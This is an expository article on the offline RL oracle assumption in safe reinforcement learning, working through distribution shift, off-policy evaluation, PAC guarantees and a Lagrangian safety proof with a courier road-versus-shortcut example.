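# The offline RL oracle assumption in safe reinforcement learning

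## Learning from a fixed dataset under a safety limit

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In safe RL, the program should earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of harm below a given level. Where live trial and error is too dangerous, researchers train the program on records of past decisions. In their proofs, they often assume they have an offline RL oracle, a procedure that takes a fixed dataset and a reward function and returns a policy (a rule for acting) whose value is close to the best possible. Whether any real algorithm can do this depends largely on the data.

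### Policies and their value

RL theory describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise.

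The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over randomness in the policy and the environment. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph on how much data RL needs, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call this bound the effective horizon because it reflects how far ahead rewards still matter. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps.

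A policy also has an occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and action, written as a distribution:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …]

where Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the process is in state s at step t and the policy takes action a. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. The value of the policy is then its average reward under d, multiplied by the effective horizon. This form suits offline learning because a dataset also has a distribution over states and actions, so one can lay the two side by side.

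### What a fixed dataset takes away

In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the learner gets only a dataset of n past transitions, whereas an online learner gathers its own data by acting, observing the result and adjusting. Each transition records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The rule that chose those actions is called the behaviour policy, and it is often unknown to the learner. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a health-care example in which the data are treatment histories and the behaviour policy is whatever the patients' physicians did.

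Chen and colleagues assume, as theorists usually do, that each state–action pair in the dataset is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A real log consists of whole trajectories, in which each step leads to the next. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), an introduction to offline RL theory, lists a set of conditions under which learning is feasible from trajectories but not from independent draws.

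Learning offline is useful mostly because trial and error can be dangerous and expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that cannot safely crash thousands of times and a network controller that cannot overload a live network to find a better routing rule. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a partially trained policy.

An online learner that overestimates an action's value can try the action, receive less reward than expected and lower its estimate. An offline learner cannot make this correction. Levine and colleagues point out that optimisation makes the problem worse, since a search for the highest estimated value tends to select actions whose value the learner has overestimated. The general problem is called distribution shift. The learned policy visits states and actions in different proportions from the data, so it relies on estimates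 that are based on little data. Some shift is necessary, because a policy that copies the behaviour policy exactly cannot improve on it.

Chen and colleagues give a minimal example with two actions, worth 1 and 0 on average, where each observation carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. All but one of the N observations are of the better action. A learner that picks the action with the higher sample average loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however large N is, because the single observation of the worse action is sometimes high by chance, and a larger N adds observations only of the better action.

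The problem gets worse in longer tasks, because one mistake takes the learner to unfamiliar states, where it is likely to make more. Levine and colleagues cite a result about imitation, where the learner copies the correct action given for every state in the dataset. Suppose it errs once in a thousand times on states like those in the data. Over H steps, the best general bound on its mistakes grows with H²/1,000. If the learner can also collect correct actions for the states it reaches by itself, the bound grows with H/1,000. For a task of 100 steps, that is 0.1 mistakes instead of 10.

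Experiments with neural networks show the same weakness. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of identical learners on 57 Atari video games. One learner played, and both trained on the resulting data in the same order. The passive learner generally failed to learn adequately, even though the same data was good enough for the active one. In a harsher test on a handful of games, the passive learner started as an exact copy of a trained player and then learned from that player's games. Its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. Passive learners did better relative to their active partners when the active player took more random actions, because the data then included more of the rarely chosen actions. Ostrovski and colleagues used an ordinary online algorithm without the corrections that offline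 methods add, so their result is evidence about the missing feedback but does not settle how well offline RL works.

### Adding a cost limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second signal, a cost c(s, a) that is never negative. The cost of a policy, V_c(π), is its expected total discounted cost, calculated just as the value is for reward. The task is to

maximise V(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ,

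where κ is the cost limit. The dataset now records a cost as well as a reward for each transition.

This limits the cost on average, which is a fairly lenient idea of safety. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe it as one of the most popular versions. They attribute its popularity to reward and cost having the same mathematical form, which lets an algorithm merge them into a single score. They also describe stricter versions, including one that requires the total cost to stay under the limit with probability 1 and another that requires the cost of every step to do so.

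The argument for offline data is also strongest where safety matters, because an online learner discovers that an action is harmful by taking it. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) names health care and smart power grids as areas where a learner has to respect a cost limit and has only logged data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) names two major challenges in learning from fixed datasets: guaranteeing that the policy performs well and guaranteeing that it is safe. Under a cost limit, having few samples of an action can mislead the learner about both performance and safety.

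### A courier with a risky shortcut

For example, a courier might choose between a road and a shortcut for each delivery. Each delivery is a separate one-step problem with one state and two actions, so discounting doesn't matter (γ = 0).

| Choice | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 1 |

The expected cost per delivery must not exceed κ = 0.25. The learner does not know the averages in the table and has to estimate them from a log.

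Let p be the probability of taking the shortcut. The expected reward is 0.6(1 − p) + 1p = 0.6 + 0.4p, and the expected cost is p. Reward rises with p, so the best permitted policy takes the shortcut a quarter of the time, the most the limit allows, and earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. Its occupancy measure is 0.75 on the road and 0.25 on the shortcut.

Neither deterministic policy does as well. Always taking the road is permitted but earns only 0.6, and always taking the shortcut earns 1 at four times the permitted cost. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but a cost limit can make randomising necessary. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, use a standard formulation that shows why. They write the CMDP as a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, whose unknowns are the entries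 of the occupancy measure. At least one optimal solution then lies at a corner of the permitted region. For the courier, that region is a line segment from "always the road" to the quarter mixture, where the cost reaches its limit.

Chemingui and colleagues get the same effect by allowing a distribution over policies. The courier could draw "always the road" with probability 3/4 or "always the shortcut" with probability 1/4, then follow the chosen policy.

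A limit on average cost still allows single deliveries to exceed it. In the example, the courier incurs a cost of 1 on one delivery in four, well above the limit of 0.25. If every delivery had to stay within the limit, the courier could not take the shortcut, and the best achievable reward would be 0.6.

Now suppose the log comes from a cautious courier who took the shortcut on 1% of deliveries. This behaviour policy earns 0.604 at an expected cost of 0.01. It is safe, but its log provides little information about the shortcut, the only action that could improve on it. A log of 100 deliveries contains one shortcut trip on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

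### Estimating a policy from another policy's data

Anyone deploying the quarter mixture would first want to know its reward and cost. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates these from data that another policy produced. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats OPE as the step before optimisation, because an analyst must be able to evaluate a given policy before finding the best one.

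The most direct method, importance weighting, weights each logged trip by how often the new policy would make it divided by how often the cautious courier did. The quarter mixture takes the shortcut 25 times as often as the courier did (0.25/0.01), so each shortcut trip counts 25 times. Each road trip counts about 0.76 times (0.75/0.99). The estimates below are for a log of 100 deliveries, assuming for simplicity that every trip returned exactly its average reward and cost.

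| Shortcut trips in the log | Chance of such a log | Estimated reward | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.19 or more | 0.75 or more |

Averaged over all possible logs, the estimates are exactly right, at 0.70 and 0.25. But a learner has only one log. If that log has two shortcut trips, a policy that meets the limit appears to incur twice the allowed cost, and with three the estimated reward is higher than any policy could earn. The first row is worrying for safety because when the log has no shortcut trips, the method estimates a cost of zero for every policy, including the one that always takes the shortcut.

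Positivity, the usual formal requirement for OPE, does not rule this out. It requires the behaviour policy to give some probability to every action the new policy might take. The cautious courier satisfies it, since 1% is more than zero. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that a finite dataset may still leave out some of the states and actions that matter.

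The weights multiply across the steps of a trajectory. If a trajectory consisted of three deliveries in a row, a run of three shortcuts would count 25³ = 15,625 times. Levine and colleagues say that the resulting estimates vary too much to be useful in many practical problems, even after refinements. Other methods fit a value function to the data instead of using weights. According to *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these can be badly biased where the data cover few of the relevant states and actions. The log without shortcut trips contains no information about the shortcut's cost, so any estimate of that cost would be the fitted function's extrapolation. Chemingui and colleagues consider OPE so unstable that they designed the practical version of their algorithm to avoid it.

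### What the data would have to be like

A longer log would help the courier's learner. With 299 deliveries, the chance that the log has no shortcut trips drops below 5%, and 10,000 deliveries would include about 100 such trips. But a bad log is possible at any length, so theorists let the guarantee fail with probability at most δ over the random draw of the dataset, where δ is a small number chosen in advance. They also let the learned policy fall short of the best one by a small amount ε, called the suboptimality gap.

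In 2020, Levine and colleagues wrote that they knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy in this sense. That was arguably too pessimistic even then, since Che credits one such result to work from 2008. But that result requires data that cover every possible policy, and the cautious courier's log comes nowhere near that. A safety proof that assumes an offline RL oracle takes such a guarantee for granted. What must be true of data like the courier's for a learner to find the best permitted policy with high probability?

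## What the oracle promises

Let π̂ be the policy that an offline RL oracle returns for a dataset of n transitions and a reward function f. Write V_f(π) for the value of a policy π when f supplies the rewards, and V_f* for the highest value any policy can reach. The usual guarantee is that, for any δ between 0 and 1,

Pr[V_f* − V_f(π̂) ≤ ε(n, δ)] ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the random draw of the dataset. The permitted gap ε(n, δ) shrinks as the dataset grows, and widens if the user wants a smaller chance of failure. Cost doesn't appear in the definition, so a safety proof includes it through f, by giving the oracle a score that combines reward and cost.

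Learning theorists call this a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, where δ stands behind "probably" and ε behind "approximately". Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys such results and observes that nearly all of them have roughly the same form:

data needed ≈ coverage × complexity × (a power of the horizon) × log(1/δ) / ε²

The coverage factor is larger when the data give less support to the target policy, and the complexity factor grows with the size of the problem. Halving ε takes four times as much data, but cutting the failure probability δ from 5% to 0.1% takes only about 2.3 times as much.

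### The log in hand

The guarantee is a probability over all the datasets that could have been collected, but a user has only one of them. With 299 deliveries by the cautious courier, the chance of a log with no shortcut trips is at most 5%, so an oracle could return a bad policy for every such log and still meet the guarantee at δ = 5%. This means a user with one of these logs can't rely on the guarantee to get a good policy.

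*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) proves a lower bound on the amount of data needed for learning. The proof constructs a family of problems in which the dataset has at least a δ chance of containing no useful transitions. When that happens, the algorithm can only guess, so in at least one of the problems it has at least a δ chance of falling short of the best average reward per step by 1/2 or more.

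Stating a probability based on one particular log requires a Bayesian method. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) takes this approach, estimating a distribution over each policy's true value given the data. The method needs a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing the data. If the log contains no trips along the shortcut, the estimate for the shortcut would mostly repeat the prior.

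Papers also differ on whether n counts transitions or whole trajectories. In a 100-step task, a dataset with n = 1,000 could therefore hold 1,000 transitions or 100,000.

### A guarantee on average

Chemingui and colleagues define their oracle without δ. It returns a distribution over policies, O(D), and its guarantee is

E_D E_{π∼O(D)}[V_f* − V_f(π)] ≤ ε(n)

The inner average is over the policies in the returned distribution, and the outer one is over datasets. Under good coverage, according to the paper, ε(n) typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Even when the average gap is small, the gap can be very large for a few datasets or a few of the returned policies, which matters to a hospital that deploys one policy learned from one set of records.

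Markov's inequality limits how likely large gaps are. If a quantity is never negative, the chance that it reaches a positive level a is at most its average divided by a. The gap is never negative, because no policy beats the best one. An expected gap of 0.02 therefore guarantees only that the chance of a gap of 0.4 or more is at most 0.02/0.4 = 5%.

The courier example shows that this bound can be exact. Without the cost limit, the best policy always takes the shortcut and earns 1. Always taking the road earns 0.6, a gap of 0.4. A learner that returns the road policy for 5% of logs and the shortcut policy for the rest has an expected gap of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

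Markov's inequality guarantees a gap below 0.02 for 95% of datasets only if the expected gap is at most 0.001. If the expected gap shrinks like 1/√n, reducing it from 0.02 to 0.001 takes 400 times as much data. Proving the high-probability version directly avoids most of this increase, because the amount of data then depends on δ only logarithmically.

Converting in the other direction is easier:

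expected gap ≤ ε(n, δ) + δ × V_max

where V_max is the largest possible value, assuming rewards are never negative. The extra term allows for the worst result on every failed dataset. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100, so δ = 5% adds up to 5 to the expected gap, and δ = 0.1% adds up to 0.1. If the guarantee holds for every δ, the user can make the extra term small at little expense in data. If it holds only for one fixed δ, no amount of data will remove the term.

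### Keeping the best of several policies

A standard way to turn an average guarantee into a high-probability one is to split the data into, say, five parts and train a policy on each. If each policy has an expected gap of 0.02, then by Markov's inequality each has at most a 1/2 chance of a gap of 0.04 or more. The chance that all five have gaps that large is at most 1/32, or about 3%. So the chance that at least one policy has a gap below 0.04 is at least 31/32, or about 97%. The user then only has to find out which one.

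A user with online access could run each policy for a while and compare the results, but offline the comparison has to come from logged data. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) study how to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best candidate. Accurate off-policy evaluation would be enough, since the user could estimate every candidate's value and keep the policy with the highest estimate. They proved that, in the worst case, choosing a policy takes no less data than estimating every value.

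The proof turns a selection method into an evaluation method. To find the value of a policy π, it adds a first step with two options: stop and collect a known reward x, or continue and follow π. If the method selects stopping, π is worth less than x, or at most slightly more. Repeating this with a different x halves the range of possible values each time, so seven comparisons narrow a range of 0 to 100 to less than 1. The known difficulty of evaluation therefore applies to selection too. For some problems, selection needs at least A^(H−1)/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. With two actions and 21 steps, A^(H−1) is more than a million.

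Selection can be much easier than this, and trivial if all the candidates are equally good. Liu and colleagues also point out that evaluation takes a reasonable amount of data if the log covers every candidate and the learner can represent the relevant value functions. But when they trained 90 policies on ordinary Atari data, varying two settings of one offline algorithm, a standard method for estimating each policy's value ranked the policies poorly.

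Suppose the user sets aside 20 of the courier's 100 deliveries for testing. The chance that none of them used the shortcut is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and in that case the test data can't show whether the shortcut is better than the road.

Picking the highest estimate favours overestimated policies, just as it favours overestimated actions. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this happens even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose five policies are all worth 0.6 and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate then averages about 0.72. For the same reason, a user who picks the policy with the lowest estimated cost tends to underestimate that policy's cost.

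Chemingui and colleagues also define a "stochastic" oracle, which returns a near-optimal distribution over policies and a noisy but unbiased estimate of its value. They call it weaker because the general version of their algorithm needs the exact value. However, computing an unbiased estimate from logged data is a form of off-policy evaluation, so this oracle assumes more about the data than one that returns only policies.

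### What "near-optimal" leaves open

Most guarantees allow a small gap, but some proofs assume an exactly optimal policy. Sometimes a small enough gap implies that the policy is optimal. For example, without the cost limit, a courier has only two deterministic policies, and the suboptimal one has a gap of 0.4. A learner that returns a deterministic policy with a gap below 0.4 must therefore have found the optimal one.

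The gap may also be an average over starting states. If 1% of patients start in a state where the policy loses 1 and the rest lose nothing, the average gap is only 0.01. *Near-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Double Variance Reduction* (2021) uses a stricter definition, in which the gap must be below ε from every starting state.

The choice of comparator policy makes a bigger difference. Suppose the courier had never taken the shortcut, and the learner returns "always the road". Still ignoring cost, this policy's gap is 0.4 against the best of all policies, but zero against both the best policy the data cover and the courier's own behaviour. A guarantee against a baseline like the courier's behaviour places much weaker requirements on the data, but the user can't tell from it whether a much better policy exists.

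Safety proofs often involve calling the oracle with many reward functions. This requires no new data because the user can calculate any combination of the logged rewards and costs. Chemingui and colleagues argue that the same error rate applies to all these combinations, perhaps up to a constant factor, because most measures of coverage depend little on the reward function.

Even so, a guarantee that holds for each reward function separately is weaker than one that holds for all of them at once. Suppose an oracle fails on 5% of datasets for each of 20 reward functions, and the failures never overlap. Then the oracle fails for one of the functions on every dataset. Choosing the function before seeing the data carries a 5% risk of failure, but choosing it afterwards could lead to failure every time. Safety algorithms often choose it afterwards, because they adjust the weight on cost in response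 to what they have already learned from the same dataset.

If the list of reward functions is fixed in advance, the user can divide the failure probability δ among them. With 100 functions and a total δ of 5%, each gets 0.05%, which takes about 2.5 times as much data as a single function at 5%. If the weight on cost can take any value in a range, the proof needs a guarantee that holds for the whole class of reward functions at once.

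A statistical guarantee also doesn't limit how long the calculation takes. For prediction problems, *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) explains that the data needed to choose among a set of candidate functions grows with the logarithm of the set's size, but the time for the standard exhaustive search grows with the size itself. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the natural logarithm is about 69, while the search has to check about 10³⁰ functions. An offline RL oracle could therefore be possible in principle, given the data, but impractical to run.

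### Other oracles in reinforcement learning

In RL theory, "oracle" usually means a calculation that the theorist assumes a computer can do efficiently. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, compare several of these and ask which are the weakest that would suffice. They study environments with complex observations, such as images, but only a few underlying states. One oracle predicts a number from a single observation, and another predicts a number from a pair of observations, such as the chance that one came directly after the other. They prove that, under a mild condition, the oracle for pairs is necessary and sufficient for efficient exploration. If the learner can return to earlier observations at will, the oracle for single observations is enough.

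These regression oracles assume that the data are drawn independently and that the true function belongs to a known class, but they only have to be accurate on average over the distribution that produced the data. An offline RL oracle, by contrast, has to return a good policy even if that policy visits states and actions that are rare in the data.

Suppose a regression oracle trained on the cautious courier's log predicts the road's reward correctly at 0.6 but predicts 0 for the shortcut, whose reward is 1. Shortcut trips make up 1% of the data, so the average squared error is only 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. The oracle is accurate by the standard of regression, but a learner that acts on its predictions will choose the road and earn 0.4 less than it would on the shortcut.

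Golowich and colleagues give conditions under which regression is enough. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it uses regression to predict, for each action, the reward plus the best estimated value from the next state onwards. The final policy takes the action with the highest prediction. If each prediction has a mean squared error of at most e on the data (after rescaling values to lie between 0 and 1), and no policy visits any underlying state more than C times as often as the data do, then

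gap ≤ 2H³ × √(C × A × e)

The courier's problem has one step, one state and two actions, so H = 1, C = 1 and A = 2. If the error is 0.01 for each action separately, the gap is at most 0.28, which rules out the road. The regression oracle supplies the predictions, but the factor C and the accuracy for every action depend on the data.

A planning oracle takes a model of the environment and finds the best policy for that model, without learning from data. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency*, Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi (2026) combine a planning oracle with what they call an "offline" estimation oracle, which fits a model to a batch of trajectories. "Offline" describes only how the model is fitted, since the learner as a whole works online, alternating between collecting trajectories and improving its policy.

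*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) makes the assumption in safe RL that looks most like an offline RL oracle. It assumes a black-box learner that, for any reward function and any set of permitted policies, returns a policy within ε of the best one in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula is almost the same as the offline one, but this learner collects its own data by following permitted policies for as many episodes as it needs.

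Their algorithm, SABRE, uses the learner to find out which actions are safe. It starts with one policy that it knows to be safe and a set of possible safety rules. It then rewards the learner for reaching states where the remaining rules disagree, asks for safety labels there, and discards the rules that the labels contradict. Finally, it calls the learner with the real reward, permitting only policies that are safe under every remaining rule. If the true rule was in the original set, SABRE never takes an unsafe action. (Bennett and colleagues use the term "offline oracle" for the source of the labels, such as a person who answers between episodes.)

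SABRE also has to divide δ among its calls. Half goes to the final call, and the exploratory calls share a quarter. The learner can meet the smaller δ for each call by running more episodes, but with a fixed log, a smaller δ means accepting a larger ε.

For small problems, Bennett and colleagues can replace their black-box oracle with an existing algorithm that provably satisfies their assumption. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) also assumes an oracle, then proves that a particular algorithm, using data accumulated over successive rounds, satisfies the assumption with probability at least 1 − δ.

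No algorithm can do the same for every offline dataset. The courier who never used the shortcut could be in either of two worlds. The road is worth 0.6 in both, but the shortcut is worth 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The log looks the same in both worlds, however long it is. If the learner's policy takes the shortcut with probability q, it loses 0.4(1 − q) in the first world and 0.4q in the second, so it loses at least 0.2 in one of them. More computing power would not help, and an offline learner can't try the shortcut. Assuming an offline RL oracle therefore means assuming that the data rule out cases like this.

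## How a safety proof uses the oracle

An offline RL oracle maximises a single reward function, so on its own it can't keep a policy within a cost limit. O3SRL (Online Optimization for Offline Safe RL), which Chemingui and colleagues proposed in 2025, therefore subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. It calls the oracle repeatedly, raising the weight after a policy exceeds the limit and lowering it after one stays under. The proof that this works is short, but it needs several conditions besides a good oracle.

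### Merging reward and cost

The price is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative. O3SRL replaces the reward of every logged transition with the score

r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ)

A constant (1 − γ)κ per step adds up to κ over a discounted trajectory, so the total score of a policy is

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(V_c(π) − κ)

A policy loses λ for each unit its cost is over the limit and gains λ for each unit it is under.

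For the courier, the road scores 0.6 + 0.25λ and the shortcut scores 1 − 0.75λ. The shortcut scores higher when λ is below 0.4, and the road does when λ is above it. At the optimal multiplier, λ* = 0.4, both score 0.7, and so does every mixture of them, including the best permitted policy, which takes the shortcut a quarter of the time.

With λ fixed, an oracle's choice jumps from one extreme to the other around λ*. Chemingui and colleagues saw a similar jump in a simulated drone task. When they fixed λ at the third of five values, the drone's cost was 2.47 times the limit, and at the fourth it was zero. O3SRL therefore lets λ move and averages the resulting policies:

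1. Calculate the score of every logged transition at the current λ.
2. Call the oracle on the rescored data to get a policy.
3. Raise λ if the policy's cost is above κ and lower it if the cost is below κ, keeping λ between 0 and a cap C.
4. After T rounds, return a mixture that draws one of the T policies at random and follows it, along with the average λ.

Suppose that λ starts at 0 and changes each round by 0.1 times the policy's excess cost, and that the oracle is exact and picks the road in a tie. The oracle returns the shortcut in the first six calls, which raises λ to 0.45. It then repeats a cycle of returning the road three times and the shortcut once. After 100 rounds, 29 of the policies take the shortcut, so the mixture's cost is 0.29. After 1,000 rounds, its cost is 0.254. The limit holds only on average over the draw, so anyone who draws one policy and keeps it has about a one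 in four chance of always taking the shortcut.

### The proof, line by line

Let λₜ be the multiplier in round t and πₜ the policy the oracle returns for λₜ. Let π̄ be the final mixture, λ̄ the average multiplier and ε₀ the oracle's suboptimality gap.

The proof also assumes that the rule for updating λ is a no-regret rule, meaning that in the long run it does as well, per round, as the best fixed λ chosen with hindsight. Here "well" means a low score, because the multiplier's job is to penalise excess cost. For every fixed λ between 0 and C,

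sum of L(πₜ, λₜ) ≤ sum of L(πₜ, λ) + R_T

where the regret R_T grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

Theorem 1 first compares π̄ with any other policy π:

| Line of the proof | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| L(π, λ̄) = average of L(π, λₜ) | The score is linear in λ |
| ≤ average of L(πₜ, λₜ) + ε₀ | πₜ is within ε₀ of the best policy at λₜ |
| ≤ average of L(πₜ, λ̄) + ε₀ + R_T/T | No-regret rule, with λ̄ as the fixed multiplier |
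| = L(π̄, λ̄) + ε₀ + R_T/T | π̄ is the mixture of the πₜ |

The other half compares λ̄ with any other multiplier λ. By the no-regret rule, L(π̄, λ) is at least the average of L(πₜ, λₜ) minus R_T/T. By the oracle's guarantee, that average is at least the average of L(π̄, λₜ) minus ε₀, and the average of L(π̄, λₜ) is L(π̄, λ̄). With ε = ε₀ + R_T/T, the two halves together are

L(π, λ̄) − ε ≤ L(π̄, λ̄) ≤ L(π̄, λ) + ε

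for every policy π and every λ between 0 and C. A pair like this is called an ε-approximate equilibrium. Changing only the policy can raise the score by at most ε, and changing only the multiplier can lower it by at most ε.

More rounds reduce the regret term but not ε₀, and many rounds may be needed. Online gradient descent, a standard no-regret rule that works like the courier's update above, has a regret of at most C × G × √T, where G is the largest possible difference between a policy's cost and the limit. In the courier example, where G is 0.75, with a cap of C = 5, getting R_T/T down to 0.02 takes about 35,000 rounds, and each round is a complete run of offline RL.

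### From equilibrium to safety

A bound on cost follows from Theorem 1 in a few steps. Let π* be the best permitted policy. If some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, then strong duality, a standard result, guarantees a multiplier λ* at which no policy scores more than V(π*).

Chaining the two halves of the equilibrium gives, for every λ between 0 and C,

L(π̄, λ) ≥ L(π*, λ̄) − 2ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε

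The last inequality holds because π* meets the limit, so its score is at least its reward. Setting λ = 0 removes cost from the left-hand side and leaves V(π̄) ≥ V(π*) − 2ε, so the mixture's reward is at most 2ε below that of π*.

For the cost, let v = V_c(π̄) − κ be the amount by which the mixture exceeds the limit. Setting λ = C gives V(π̄) − Cv ≥ V(π*) − 2ε. The definition of λ* gives V(π̄) − λ*v ≤ V(π*). Subtracting one from the other leaves (C − λ*)v ≤ 2ε, so if C is greater than λ*,

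V_c(π̄) ≤ κ + 2ε/(C − λ*)

With ε = 0.02 and a cap of 5, the courier's mixture loses at most 0.04 of reward and exceeds the limit by at most 0.04/4.6, or about 0.009. A user who must stay within the limit could run the algorithm with a limit of 0.24 instead of 0.25. The best policy under the lower limit earns 0.004 less reward.

### The cap has to exceed λ*

The bound is useless if C is at or below λ*. With a cap of 0.3, the courier's shortcut always scores at least 0.775 and the road at most 0.675, so every oracle call returns the shortcut. The multiplier rises to 0.3 and stays there. Theorem 1 still holds, because "always the shortcut" and λ = 0.3 form an exact equilibrium under this cap, but the shortcut's cost is four times the limit. The same outcome is possible with a cap of 0.4, which equals λ*.

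Not every cap above zero is enough, although Chemingui and colleagues state that it is. They argue that if π* and λ* solve the problem and λ* is positive, then π* and λ = 1 solve it too. When λ* is positive, the best permitted policy uses up the whole cost limit, so its score is the same at every λ. For the quarter mixture, that score is 0.70. But the road scores 0.85 at λ = 1, so an exact oracle would return the road instead of the quarter mixture.

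Their own experiments show how much the cap matters. They trained simulated robots on eight tasks with caps of 2, 5 and 10. With a cap of 2, the average cost was over the limit in five tasks. The three worst were tasks in which a robot has to circle quickly without leaving a safe zone:

| Task | Cap | Cost, as a multiple of the limit | Reward (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone circling | 2 | 13.32 | 0.79 |
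| | 5 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| | 10 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Car circling | 2 | 8.07 | 0.75 |
| | 5 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| | 10 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Ball circling | 2 | 7.20 | 0.82 |
| | 5 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| | 10 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

With caps of 5 and 10, the average cost was within the limit in all eight tasks. These runs used a simplified version of the algorithm, so they don't prove that λ* was above 2 in the tasks that failed. The drop in reward between caps of 5 and 10 also suggests that training ended some way from an equilibrium, since at an exact equilibrium, raising a cap already above λ* would make no difference.

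A user who knows one policy with cost to spare can work out a sufficient cap. At λ*, no policy scores more than the best permitted reward, which can't exceed the largest possible value V_max. If the known policy π₀ costs less than κ, then

λ* ≤ (V_max − V(π₀)) / (κ − V_c(π₀))

For the courier, with the road as the known policy, the bound is (1 − 0.6)/0.25 = 1.6. In a long task with V_max = 100 and one unit of cost to spare, it could be close to 100.

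Raising the cap increases ε, and with it the possible loss of reward. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the score has a range of width 1 + λ, and an oracle's error usually grows with the range of the rewards. The regret of online gradient descent also grows in proportion to C.

### Multipliers chosen from the same data

The second line of the proof applies the oracle's guarantee at the multiplier λₜ, which depends on earlier policies that the oracle learned from the same dataset. The guarantee therefore has to hold for all the multipliers at once.

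One solution is to allow only K values of λ, fixed in advance, and divide δ equally among them. By the union bound, the chance of failure at one or more of them is at most K × δ/K = δ, whatever order the algorithm visits them in. If the oracle is deterministic, this bound also holds for any number of rounds, because calling the oracle twice with the same data and the same λ gives the same policy.

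An update rule that moves λ continuously can round it to the nearest grid value before each call. This adds at most 2 × (distance λ is moved by rounding) × G to the oracle's gap. If λ is capped at 5, costs are at most G = 100 and the grid spacing is 0.001, rounding adds at most 0.1. Covering all K = 5,001 grid values takes less than four times as much data as covering a single multiplier, because the data requirement grows only with the logarithm of K/δ.

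Dividing δ among the K multipliers requires an oracle whose guarantee holds with high probability. O3SRL assumes an oracle whose gap is small on average over datasets, so there is no δ to divide. The expected largest gap among K multipliers can then be K times the expected gap at each one. With 10 multipliers and a gap that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the dataset size, offsetting a tenfold increase takes 100 times as much data.

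### The cost of each policy

To update λ, the algorithm needs the true expected cost of the policy it has just trained. The offline RL oracle returns only the policy, so the proof relies on a second oracle that evaluates cost.

Suppose the shortcut costs 4 on one trip in four and nothing on the others, which still averages 1. A log with a single shortcut trip has a 75% chance of showing no cost. If it shows none, the learner estimates the shortcut's cost as 0, so λ stays at 0 and every oracle call returns the shortcut. The oracle's output is correct, because the shortcut is the best policy at λ = 0, so the unsafe result comes entirely from the cost estimate.

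Smaller errors carry through the proof in a predictable way. If every cost estimate is within b of the truth, the no-regret step holds with an extra error of at most C × b per round, and the bound on the excess cost becomes

2(ε + Cb)/(C − λ*)

With ε = 0.02, C = 5 and b = 0.05, the courier's cost could exceed the limit by about 0.12. Raising the cap can't bring this possible excess below 2b, which is 0.1 here.

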